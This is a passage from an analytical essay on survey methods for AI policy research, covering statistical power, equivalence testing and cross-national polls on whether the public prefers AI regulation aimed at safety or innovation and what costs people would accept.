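Ratios are less precise, however. The price of independent testing had a standard error of about $50 with 2,000 respondents. The standard error would be about $70 in each of two groups of 1,000, and about $100 for the difference between them. The survey could reliably detect a $280 difference, but would detect a $150 difference only about one time in three.

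*Taste or Scale?* (2026) uses simulated choices between cancer treatments to illustrate the problem. The simulation gave 500 "patients" and 500 "caregivers" the same preferences but made one group's choices less consistent. None of the differences in willingness to pay between the groups was statistically significant, and the paper calls them negligible. Yet one difference was about 8,000 Canadian dollars per extra month of life (p = 0.054). We know this gap is noise because the simulated groups had the same preferences, but in a real survey it could just as well be a large difference that the sample was too small to confirm.

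A test named after Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere uses all the rows at once. Researchers first fit a separate model to each title group, which takes 16 coefficients in the example. They then fit a joint model in which both groups have the same eight coefficients, plus one number for the difference in scale. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the separate models − log-likelihood of the joint model)

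The separate models have 16 free parameters and the joint model has 9, so the test has seven degrees of freedom. If the likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) exceeds 14.1, the 5% threshold, a difference in consistency alone is unlikely to explain the better fit of the separate models.

A lower value doesn't prove that the groups have the same preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, ran 5,000 simulations in which one sample weighed the attributes and the other chose at random. They showed that if the model let the scale differ, researchers could wrongly conclude that both samples had similar preferences. This is possible because random choices produce coefficients near zero, as does multiplying any set of preferences by a scale near zero. If a title made people stop reading, the test might show unchanged preferences and a lower scale. Davis and colleagues recommend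 publishing each group's scale factor and rescaled coefficients, which would let readers spot such a case.

### How many people a label test needs

If 2,000 people are split evenly between two titles, each group sees 4,000 packages with independent testing and 4,000 with no testing. (As in the earlier calculations with round numbers, this ignores the impossible package.) The standard errors are

AMCE in one group: √(0.25/4,000 + 0.25/4,000) = 1.12 points

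Difference between the two AMCEs: √(1.12² + 1.12²) = 1.58 points

Multiplying 1.58 by 2.8 gives 4.4 points, the same as in the comparison of Democrats and Republicans. This is twice the figure for the whole sample because each group has half as many people and the difference between the groups combines the errors of both. If a title lowered the AMCE of independent testing from 14 points to 12, this survey would detect the change only about one time in four.

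Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so halving the 4.4 points to 2.2 would take four times the sample, or 8,000 people. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a conjoint study of infographics, applies the same fourfold rule. Its sample could detect main effects of about 7.5 points, but only effects of about 15 points or more for interactions, in which one feature changes the effect of another. Schuessler and Freitag (2020), in *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, warn against small samples, especially for interactions, and note that researchers rarely plan their sample sizes explicitly.

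The calculation for overall support is different because each person sees only one title. Some people support almost any AI law and others almost none, so a person's twelve ratings partly repeat each other. The usual approximation for the effective number of ratings is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of ratings, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between ratings from the same person. If ρ is 0.4, the 12,000 ratings in each group are worth about 2,200 independent ones. Counting each rating as support or no support, the smallest detectable effect of the title is then 4.2 points. Treating the ratings as independent would give 1.8 points, which is far too optimistic.

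Schuessler and Freitag argue that conjoint researchers don't need to cluster standard errors by respondent. Their argument may hold for attributes that are randomized again for each package, but it shouldn't be extended to the effect on ratings of a policy label that stays the same for each respondent throughout the survey.

Doubling the number of tasks to twelve would lower the smallest detectable change in the weight of testing from 4.4 points to about 3.1, if respondents don't tire. The smallest detectable change in overall support would fall only from 4.2 points to 4.1. Researchers who mainly want to know whether a title makes a bill more popular should therefore spend their money on more respondents rather than more tasks.

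### Showing that a title makes no difference

Many label tests will find no significant effect, but that alone doesn't show that the label doesn't matter, because a small survey can easily miss a large effect. In *Arguing for a Negligible Effect* (2014), Rainey calls the argument that a nonsignificant result means no effect "quite weak". Favero and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a precisely estimated null result from one with a standard error so large that we learn little from it.

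An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin Δ, the smallest effect they would care about, and start from the hypothesis that the true effect θ is at least that large in one direction or the other. They conclude that the effect is negligible only if the data reject this. The standard procedure, which *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains, consists of two one-sided tests:

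(estimate + Δ) / standard error > 1.645

(Δ − estimate) / standard error > 1.645

The first one-sided test rules out effects of −Δ or below, and the second rules out effects of Δ or above. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

Suppose the margin is 3 points, and the AMCE of independent testing is 0.8 points higher with the Safety title than with the Innovation title. If the standard error is 1.0, this difference is 3.8 standard errors above −3 and 2.2 below +3, and its 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.4. The interval lies within the margin, so the survey supports the claim that the title has no meaningful effect on the weight of testing. If the standard error is 2.5, the distances shrink to 1.5 and 0.9 standard errors, and the interval runs from −3.3 to 4.9. The difference is still not significantly different from zero, but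 the interval extends beyond the margin, so the survey doesn't show whether the title has a meaningful effect.

With the example design, a standard error of 1.0 requires about 5,000 people, and one of 2.5 requires about 800. The usual sample of 2,000 would give a standard error of 1.58. Even if the title had no effect, the confidence interval from that sample would fit inside the margin only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 4,800 people.

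Researchers have to choose the margin independently of the data. If they see an interval of −3.3 to 4.9 and then declare that only effects above 5 points matter, they have picked a margin that the result was certain to meet. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) addresses this problem. For overall support, the margin could be the largest drop that would still leave a bill ahead. For the weight respondents give to testing, a margin of 3 points is about a fifth of the 14-point AMCE, which some readers may think too much to ignore. Researchers can also report the equivalence confidence interval (Hartman and Hidalgo 2018), the narrowest range that the data support, so that readers can judge the result against their own margins. It is ±2.4 points in the precise survey and ±4.9 in the other.

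Careless answers pull real effects towards zero, which makes the test too easy to pass. If people repeat their choices only 77% of the time, as in the replications by Clayton and colleagues, correcting for this raises the estimate in the precise survey from 0.8 to 1.1 and its standard error from 1.0 to 1.4. The 90% interval then runs from −1.1 to 3.3, which exceeds the 3-point margin. Researchers should therefore preregister whether the margin applies to recorded or corrected choices. With corrected choices, a survey would need about 8,800 people instead of 4,800 to have an 80% chance of confirming that a title has no meaningful effect.

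## What the public prefers on safety, innovation and who regulates

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They showed respondents a single table covering what AI regulation should be for, who should write it, and whether countries should act alone.

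Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

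People may find safety easier to picture than innovation, so a short text before each set of three tasks described the benefits and risks of AI in the area those tasks covered. The workplace text, for example, described productivity and economic growth as benefits and job losses as a risk.

The results for all seven countries together, calculated from the regression coefficients in the supplement, are:

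| | Share chosen | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose: safety** | 56.3% | 4.74 |
| **Purpose: innovation** | 43.7% | 4.52 |
| **Developed by governments** | 51.4% | 4.67 |
| **Developed by technology firms** | 48.6% | 4.60 |
| **International level** | 51.5% | 4.66 |
| **National level** | 48.5% | 4.60 |

The shares are marginal means, as in the earlier examples. Safety leads innovation by 12.5 points, while governments lead firms by 2.9 points and international rules lead national ones by the same amount. Purpose therefore matters more than the other two attributes combined. For example, a safety proposal developed by firms at the national level would be chosen about 53% of the time, compared with 47% for an innovation proposal developed by governments at the international level.

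The ratings differ much less. Even the least popular combination (innovation, firms, national) averages about 4.5, halfway between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support". Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulating AI doesn't depend on a specific design. That is plausible, since respondents had already rated the statement that AI requires regulation at an average of 5.3 out of 7. But no proposal mentioned a cost, so people had little reason to rate any of them low.

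### What a 12-point gap means

As with independent testing in the earlier example, the 12.5 points understate the head-to-head margin. Three rows with two levels make eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with an identical one. Of the seven possible rivals, three have the same purpose and four have the other one. The two proposals therefore had the same purpose in 3/7, or 43%, of tasks, where the share is always 50%. If p is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

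56.3% = 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × p, so p = 61%

When choosing between a proposal aimed at safety and one aimed at innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time. In the equivalent comparisons, they chose governments over firms, and international over national rules, between 52% and 53% of the time. These two margins are narrow, but with so many respondents they are clearly different from zero.

Correcting for careless answers would raise the 61% to about 65%, if these respondents answered as inconsistently as those in the replications by Clayton and colleagues. About 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Lundgren and Tallberg kept these people in the main analysis, and leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger.

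A minority with strong views can move the average, as in the invented survey where most people opposed testing, so the 61% still can't be read as the share of people who put safety first. In about 18,300 tasks, or one in seven, the two proposals differed only in purpose. Counting those choices would show more directly how often people prefer safety when everything else is equal.

### Countries that differ from the average

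The next table shows how many points each option gained over its alternative in each country. Negative numbers mean people preferred the alternative, and "n.s." marks differences that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| **China** | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| **Germany** | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
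| **India** | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| **South Africa** | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
| **United Kingdom** | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| **United States** | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |

Lundgren and Tallberg stress China as the exception, where the preference for safety is not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The Indian result is not significant either, as they acknowledge in their supplement. However, the 95% interval for China runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points, so any preference for safety there is small. The interval for India runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points, so the preference there could be moderate.

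The Indian estimate is imprecise because the online panel included few people with little education, and some of them received weights as high as 17. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 310 unweighted ones. Without weights, the safety effect is significant in both countries, but the unweighted Indian sample consists mostly of people with above-average education.

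Americans were on average indifferent between national and international rules, and the estimate is fairly precise, with an interval from about −0.9 to 1.7 points. An average near zero could still hide a split between people who want international rules and people who oppose them. Across the seven countries, people who favour cooperation even at the expense of national sovereignty clearly preferred international rules, while those who don't showed essentially no such preference.

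Each country has about the same number of respondents, so China strongly affects the small differences. Excluding China would reduce governments' average lead over firms from 2.9 points to 1.6 and raise the lead of international over national rules to 4.2.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to regulation by firms because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. They also suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth. Both explanations are reasonable, but a comparison of seven countries can't test them because the countries differ in too many other ways.

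The area being regulated affected the preference for safety less than the other two preferences. Safety led by 11.8 to 13.7 points in all three areas. Governments led firms by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but by an insignificant 0.6 in the workplace, where Brazilians and South Africans slightly preferred firms. International rules led by 5.0 points in warfare, compared with 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. The larger lead in warfare makes sense, since a country that restricts its own weapons gains little if its rivals don't.

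The preference for governments also depended on when people answered. Compared with the first set of tasks, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. The overall average implies that the lead was only about 0.6 points in the first set, where the preference for safety was already about 12 points. Perhaps people had no view on who should regulate AI until they had thought about it for a few minutes, or perhaps reading about one area changed how they saw the next. Voters who are new to the question might not care much whether a government or a firm writes the rules.

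### Who cares most about safety

Before the experiment, respondents said whether they saw AI as a risk or an opportunity and how predictable they thought its consequences were. People preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would be more in favor of government regulation, but found only limited evidence for this.

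They conclude that perceptions of AI shape what people want from regulation. The survey can't establish this, because it didn't randomly assign those perceptions. For example, a cautious temperament could make someone both worry about AI and favor safety rules.

An exploratory analysis compared elites, defined as the 1,632 people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with the 6,446 people who had none of the three. Elites' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups didn't differ significantly on international rules.

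Some of these gaps may reflect nationality rather than class. In the sample, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese were in the high-income group, compared with about 13% of Americans, Britons and Germans. The elite group therefore probably contains many people from the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, one of which also has by far the strongest preference for governments as regulators. The same problem affects the comparison by perceived risk, because Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI. Comparing people within each country would show how much of each gap remains.

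### Whether policy is out of step with the public

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI policy is systematically misaligned with what citizens want. They classify each major power's approach by the three rows of the table and compare it with the pooled preferences. The most popular combination is safety, governments and international rules, which people would choose 59% of the time and which resembles the European Union's approach. The least popular is innovation, firms and national rules, at 41%, which they consider close to American policy. China's approach falls in between, with strong state control, less international cooperation and a mix of safety and innovation goals.

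For China, the argument depends on whose preferences count. Among Chinese respondents, national government regulation for innovation would be chosen 57% of the time, and for safety 58%. The European-style combination would get 54%. China's approach may be out of line with the average of seven countries, but it is close to what Chinese respondents chose. (People living under an authoritarian government may of course hesitate to choose anything else, even in an anonymous survey.)

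The case against American policy is stronger. American respondents would choose the European-style combination 60% of the time and the one resembling US policy 40% of the time. Purpose accounts for 17 points of that 20-point gap, so the argument depends almost entirely on what people understood by "safety" and "innovation", and on whether American policy pursues one at the expense of the other.

The wording probably increased support for safety. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions who would benefit and what they need protection from, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions neither. Most people also expect regulation to protect them, and someone who wants faster innovation may want less regulation, which wasn't an option. The introductory texts made the benefits of innovation more concrete, but they couldn't change what people expect regulation to do.

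A preference for safety is also compatible with very different rules. In the warfare tasks, one respondent might have imagined a ban on autonomous weapons and another a requirement that a soldier approve each strike. We can't tell from either answer whether they would delay the release of a frontier model. The survey's examples were automated call centres, facial recognition and attack drones, so a preference for safety may not extend to independent testing of frontier AI.

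Arguments about the costs of regulation can also lower support. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo found that these arguments usually had a larger effect on support than the others they tested.

The European Union is also an imperfect example of putting safety first. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a sharp change of course by the European Commission, whose 25-page AI Continent Action Plan mentions innovation 62 times. If governments pursue both safety and innovation, classifying each government by only one of these goals exaggerates the differences between them.

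A different question can even lead to the opposite conclusion. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% answered 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) therefore describes the public and the White House as "in sync", although the question did not ask respondents to give anything up for AI leadership.

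According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. In all six countries, people generally opposed letting companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. But they wanted regulation only for high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about the details.

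The evidence is consistent with Americans wanting more regulation than they have, but it doesn't show that they want the European model. In the conjoint survey, they preferred governments to firms as regulators by only 2.8 points and had no clear preference for international rules.

### Why surveys disagree about international bodies

Two other surveys make Americans look much keener on international governance. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, report early results from a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Between June and August 2024, respondents compared proposals for an international AI agreement with four attributes:

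| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| **Participating countries** | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 |
| **Who leads the writing** | The United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| **Enforcement** | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| **Focus** | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or general risk |

Broad participation had the strongest effect. Respondents also preferred agreements with some form of enforcement and agreements led by the United Nations. Gallego and colleagues report the preference for UN leadership across countries.

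Surprisingly, agreements on user data did best in the conjoint, even though people most often put autonomous weapons and job displacement first when they ranked their concerns directly. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better for privacy. That would be consistent with the strong preference for international rules on warfare in the seven-country survey, since someone can believe that only an international agreement could control autonomous weapons and still doubt that countries would keep it.

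*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results of a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans. Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10, and 48% rated it 10. Respondents then answered a single question about whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

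"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. But some respondents may have meant it literally, because the question was about trust and many Americans have little trust in anyone who might govern AI. If so, they rejected every institution on the list, and the finding that Americans prefer partnerships applies only to people who trust at least one of those institutions.

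Each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring raised their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and their odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%, but made no significant difference to the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

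The three surveys offered different alternatives to an international body, which could explain much of the disagreement. Every proposal in the experiment by Gallego and colleagues was an international agreement, so the forced choices can show which agreement people like best, but not whether they would rather have national rules. The separate ratings indicate considerable support for global governance, but people can rate an agreement highly and still prefer a national law.

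In the RAND question, the national alternative was the US government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of Americans trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% have little or no trust in it. Lundgren and Tallberg instead described national regulation as rules set by each country, and separately varied whether governments or firms would write them. A respondent who distrusts the US government could therefore avoid a government proposal without choosing an international one.

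People may also have imagined different member countries. The seven-country survey's phrase, "Rules agreed internationally by many countries", probably suggests that China would take part, while a "multinational partnership" could consist of the United States and its allies. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that people in the United States and China trust their own government most and the rival government least. If Americans assume that China would help write the rules, their distrust of its government could cancel out whatever they like about cooperation.

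The surveys also differed in what the international body would do. An organisation that operates advanced AI systems has to share the technology among its members, while one that regulates those systems only has to agree on rules. Someone might trust a group of countries to run a joint laboratory but not to write laws for American companies, or the other way round.

Support for international governance also depends on how much control a country would give up. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a poll from spring 2026, 49% of Americans chose international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), while 41% chose full American control over the country's own AI path. Republicans were the only group that preferred control. The overall result is more favourable to international governance than the near-tie in the conjoint survey, but far from the consensus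 that Americans show on monitoring.

A conjoint survey could test these explanations by splitting the "level" row in two. One row would vary which countries take part, such as the United States alone, the United States and its allies, or all major powers including China. The other would vary what the body does, from sharing test results to deciding whether a model may be released. If Americans supported a body of allies but rejected it once China joined, the near-zero average in the seven-country survey would reflect whom they expected to cooperate with, and would be poor evidence of their view of cooperation itself.

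## How support for AI rules changes when a cost is stated

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation was six points higher than in December 2025, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans favored it. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, mentioned no cost.

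No conjoint survey seems to have varied testing, disclosure, deployment limits and economic benefit together, with or without policy labels. Such a survey could show what people would give up for each rule. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint table nor the one Gallego and colleagues used for international agreements included costs. The evidence on costs therefore comes from separate studies. In some, respondents read about jobs or profits that depend on the AI in question. In others, they say whether they would accept slower innovation or a Chinese lead in AI.

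### Jobs and profits

The closest thing to a conjoint with an economic cost is a 2019 experiment reported in Ehret (2022), *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*. In it, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China saw five pairs of algorithms, a shorthand for AI systems of all kinds, and had to choose which algorithm in each pair should be prohibited. Banning an algorithm that would create jobs means losing those jobs, so the experiment attached a cost to a strict deployment limit.

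Seven attributes of the algorithm varied at random. Two were economic: the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, and whether the algorithm would create jobs and for whom. The others were privacy, discrimination, how easily people could understand the algorithm, where it would be used, and whether it made choices between humans and things. The next table shows how some of these attributes changed the chance that respondents prohibited an algorithm, in percentage points. As before, "n.s." marks effects not significant at the 5% level.

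| | High risk of unemployment | Creates new jobs | Collects data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| **United Kingdom** | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| **Chile** | +11 | −9 | −3 (n.s.) | +9 |
| **China** | +7 | −13 | +9 (n.s.) | +4 (n.s.) |
| **India** | +7 | −7 (n.s.) | +8 | +2 (n.s.) |

(The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.)

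New jobs roughly offset the effect of threatened unemployment on support for a ban. Compared with an algorithm with neither feature, one with both was about 2 points more likely to be banned in Germany and Chile, 3 points less likely in the United Kingdom and 6 points less likely in China. These differences are too small and mixed to support Ehret's claim that the benefits outweigh the push to prohibit. The near balance is still striking because the job losses threatened people like the respondent, while the new jobs went to society as a whole.

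British respondents also gave about equal weight to new jobs and a breach of privacy, with effects of 14 points each in opposite directions. Germans gave privacy more weight, at 22 points compared with 13 for jobs. The jobs attribute varied by type of occupation (labour-intensive or capital-intensive), not by number of jobs, so it can't show how many jobs people would give up to protect their data.

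To find out when people favour a ban, Ehret predicted their choices for algorithms with several good or bad features at once. The worst algorithm shared private data without consent, discriminated, weighed humans against money, and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and threatened none, Germans were more likely to ban it than the average algorithm, and people in the other four countries were no less likely to. The best algorithm let users control their data and had none of the other faults. Even when it threatened jobs and created none, Germans were less likely to ban it than the average algorithm, and people in the other countries banned it about as often as the average one.

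Ehret's conclusion that ethical problems vastly outweigh economic benefits rests on comparing four bad features with two good ones. When the effects are taken one attribute at a time, only Germans clearly put more weight on the ethical pair, consent and discrimination. Together, those two attributes moved German choices by 39 points, compared with 28 for the two economic attributes. The corresponding figures were 24 and 25 in Britain, and 13 and 20 in China.

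The sample is also small for comparisons between countries. If respondents were split equally, each country would have about 186 people and 1,864 profiles, or 466 profiles for each of the four levels of unemployment risk. The earlier sample-size calculation then gives a smallest detectable effect of about 9 points within a country and 13 points for a difference between two countries. Ehret found few significant differences between countries in how people reacted to job losses, but the sample was too small to detect most differences of a realistic size. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men.

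Respondents had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so their choices cannot confirm Ehret's suggestion that people want to ban AI systems that cause unemployment. In separate ratings on a seven-point scale, respondents disapproved of algorithms with a high unemployment risk, but someone can disapprove of a technology without wanting to outlaw it. The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years.

Sacchi and Buzzelli describe a larger and more recent survey in Social Europe (2026). Researchers from four institutions in Italy, Denmark, the United Kingdom and South Korea questioned 24,493 people in eleven countries, nine in Europe plus South Korea and the United States. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. The survey asked directly how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers in three situations.

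Support for strict regulation was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. No academic paper on these scenarios seems to have appeared yet, and the article gives no figures for these differences.

Respondents apparently saw higher profits as a benefit, though a smaller one than jobs. I would have expected higher profits to make people angrier, since firms would be gaining at their workers' expense, but perhaps job losses that help nobody seem pointless.

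Sacchi and Buzzelli found that ideology predicted preferences better than any other personal characteristic they examined, with people on the left wanting stricter rules. The scenario mattered at least as much as ideology. When it included new jobs, the predicted level of regulation people wanted fell across the political spectrum, and only people on the left still wanted at least moderate regulation, by a small margin. Radical-right voters were as sensitive to the job effects as anyone else. Sacchi and Buzzelli use these findings to urge progressive parties to campaign for labour-oriented AI rules, so their article has a political purpose, although the survey comes from academic researchers.

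The paper also reports that support for strict rules tends to be lower in Denmark and Norway than in the United Kingdom and the United States, and suggests that generous unemployment insurance makes people less worried about losing jobs to AI. Eleven countries are too few to test this, because they differ in so many other ways.

If people prefer weaker rules in a scenario with new jobs, that doesn't establish that they would accept weaker rules in exchange for jobs, because the scenario changes two things at once. Strict rules might prevent the new jobs, and they are also less necessary because displaced workers have somewhere to go. A person who wants weaker rules in that scenario may be responding only to the reduced need for them. The same problem affects the jobs attribute in Ehret's experiment. To isolate the effect of lost jobs, researchers would have to keep the harm from AI fixed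 and vary only the number of new jobs the rule would prevent, for example 10,000 or 100,000.

Information about jobs can have a much weaker effect. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told people how technology would affect different kinds of workers, and this changed support for AI regulation only modestly. This may be because people can doubt a prediction about jobs but are asked to accept a hypothetical scenario as true. If so, the scenarios probably exaggerate how much real news about jobs would change support.

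### Slower innovation and national competition

Politicians who oppose strict AI rules more often warn about lost speed than about lost jobs. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports a British poll from May 2026 in which around two thirds backed tighter regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation. In another British poll, of 1,928 people in late 2025, 89% agreed that safety should come before speed in the rollout of AI products. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites this result as evidence that the government is out of step with the public. The second poll asked people to agree with a principle, which is easy to do, and giving up "speed" hardly sounds like a sacrifice, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

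Fathom designed its American survey to find out what people would give up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that Fathom interviewed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026. Respondents rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then considered principles with costs attached, then chose between competing positions.

In the second step, 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% said the same of trust and verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom reports that support barely moved. But these percentages combine all degrees of "important", so they would not show people moving from "very important" to a weaker form of "important". Respondents had also just rated the principles without costs, and some probably wanted to be consistent. In addition,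 liability is a cost to companies, which most respondents don't own.

The either/or questions produced closer results:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that work keeps its meaning and economic security | Let market forces decide | 66% | 23% |
| Active support for workers | Market adaptation | 59% | 32% |
| Shared decision-making | Leave decisions to companies | 53% | 35% |
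| Public AI infrastructure | Private companies | 50% | 37% |
| International coordination on AGI | Full US control over its AI path | 49% | 41% |

The last row is the most relevant to frontier AI. When Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. The questions behind the 83% and 49% figures were about different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a stated cost reduced support. Someone can want a slowdown and still want her own government to manage it. The 8-point lead for coordination is real but small, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

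In a cleaner comparison from the same survey, support for international cooperation was 47% in general and 34% when it required the United States to cede control, according to Axios. If nobody moved in the other direction, more than a quarter of supporters withdrew their support. The 34% is also well below the 49% who chose coordination over full American control, possibly because that question made people choose between two options, while this one let them reject the loss of control without endorsing an alternative.

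*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if this potentially meant ceding the lead to China. Among Republicans, supporters of regulation still outnumbered opponents. By contrast, Fathom concludes that people want trustworthy AI, "but not at the cost of American leadership". However, its figures on AGI are about control, not leadership, and a country can lead in AI while sharing control.

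Swartz works for Change Research, which conducted the survey between 3 and 7 April 2026. The firm polls mostly for Democratic and progressive clients and uses the results to promote its data portal. In March 2025 it asked 2,299 voters whether they wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. A majority again did, including majorities in both parties. Most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so they apparently value the lead but would risk some of it for safety.

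Both sets of results make sense if Americans object more to giving other countries a say than to falling behind. With strict domestic rules, the United States might lose its lead, but Americans would still decide what happens to American companies. That is my reading of two surveys with different questions, and a single survey that varied both the loss of the lead and other countries' say could easily contradict it.

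People outside the United States may worry less about their country's place in the AI race. *Itt a felmérés* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind if this guaranteed safety. Neither country leads the race, so their citizens have less to lose than Americans do. No real rule can guarantee safety, however, and the same respondents might be much less willing to accept falling behind in exchange for a test that catches half of the dangerous models.

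Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May which kind of AI regulation should take priority. Eighty percent chose protecting public interests and 19% chose promoting innovation. Support for protection varied more by age (66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those aged 65 and over) than by party (77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, and Fox News has no obvious stake in the answer apart from an interest in a newsworthy result.

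The 80% figure measures stated priorities, and respondents could give that answer without believing that protecting the public would slow innovation at all. The phrase "public interests" is also appealing. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint survey, Americans chose safety over innovation about 65% of the time when the two proposals differed in purpose.

Voters in the Fox News poll split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Fathom's result looks similar excluding people without a preference, with 54% for coordination. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological leadership, also offered the options of working with a small or a large group of allies, and only 19% of Republicans wanted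 to work independently. Gallup's question covered developing AI as well as governing it, so the two aren't fully comparable. Still, many Republicans who reject coordinating with "other countries" may be willing to work with allies.

Opposition to rules may also grow as more people use AI. Fathom found that the heaviest users were the most willing to give up governance for faster progress. They were also younger, more often male and slightly more Republican than other respondents, so their use of AI may not be the reason. Navigator Research found that even heavy users and fans of AI wanted more regulation, but it didn't ask them to accept slower progress in return.

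### Costs in words and costs in amounts

Suppose that each person has a limit L, the largest cost she would accept for a rule. If a question states a cost c, the share of people who support the rule is

S(c) = share of people whose L is at least c

When the question contains the phrase "even if it slows innovation", each respondent compares her limit with whatever delay she has in mind. Researchers learn neither the limit nor the delay. The invented table below shows how much can stay hidden. It gives support for mandatory independent testing in two countries:

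| Delay stated in the question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 89% | 89% |
| **One month** | 86% | 86% |
| **Six months** | 50% | 83% |
| **One year** | 20% | 80% |

A survey might ask people in two countries whether they would support a law even if it delayed AI releases. If they imagine a delay of about a month, 86% in each country say yes. But a law that delays releases by six months would divide Country A evenly and remain very popular in Country B. Legislators who saw only the 86% figure might pass the same law in both countries.

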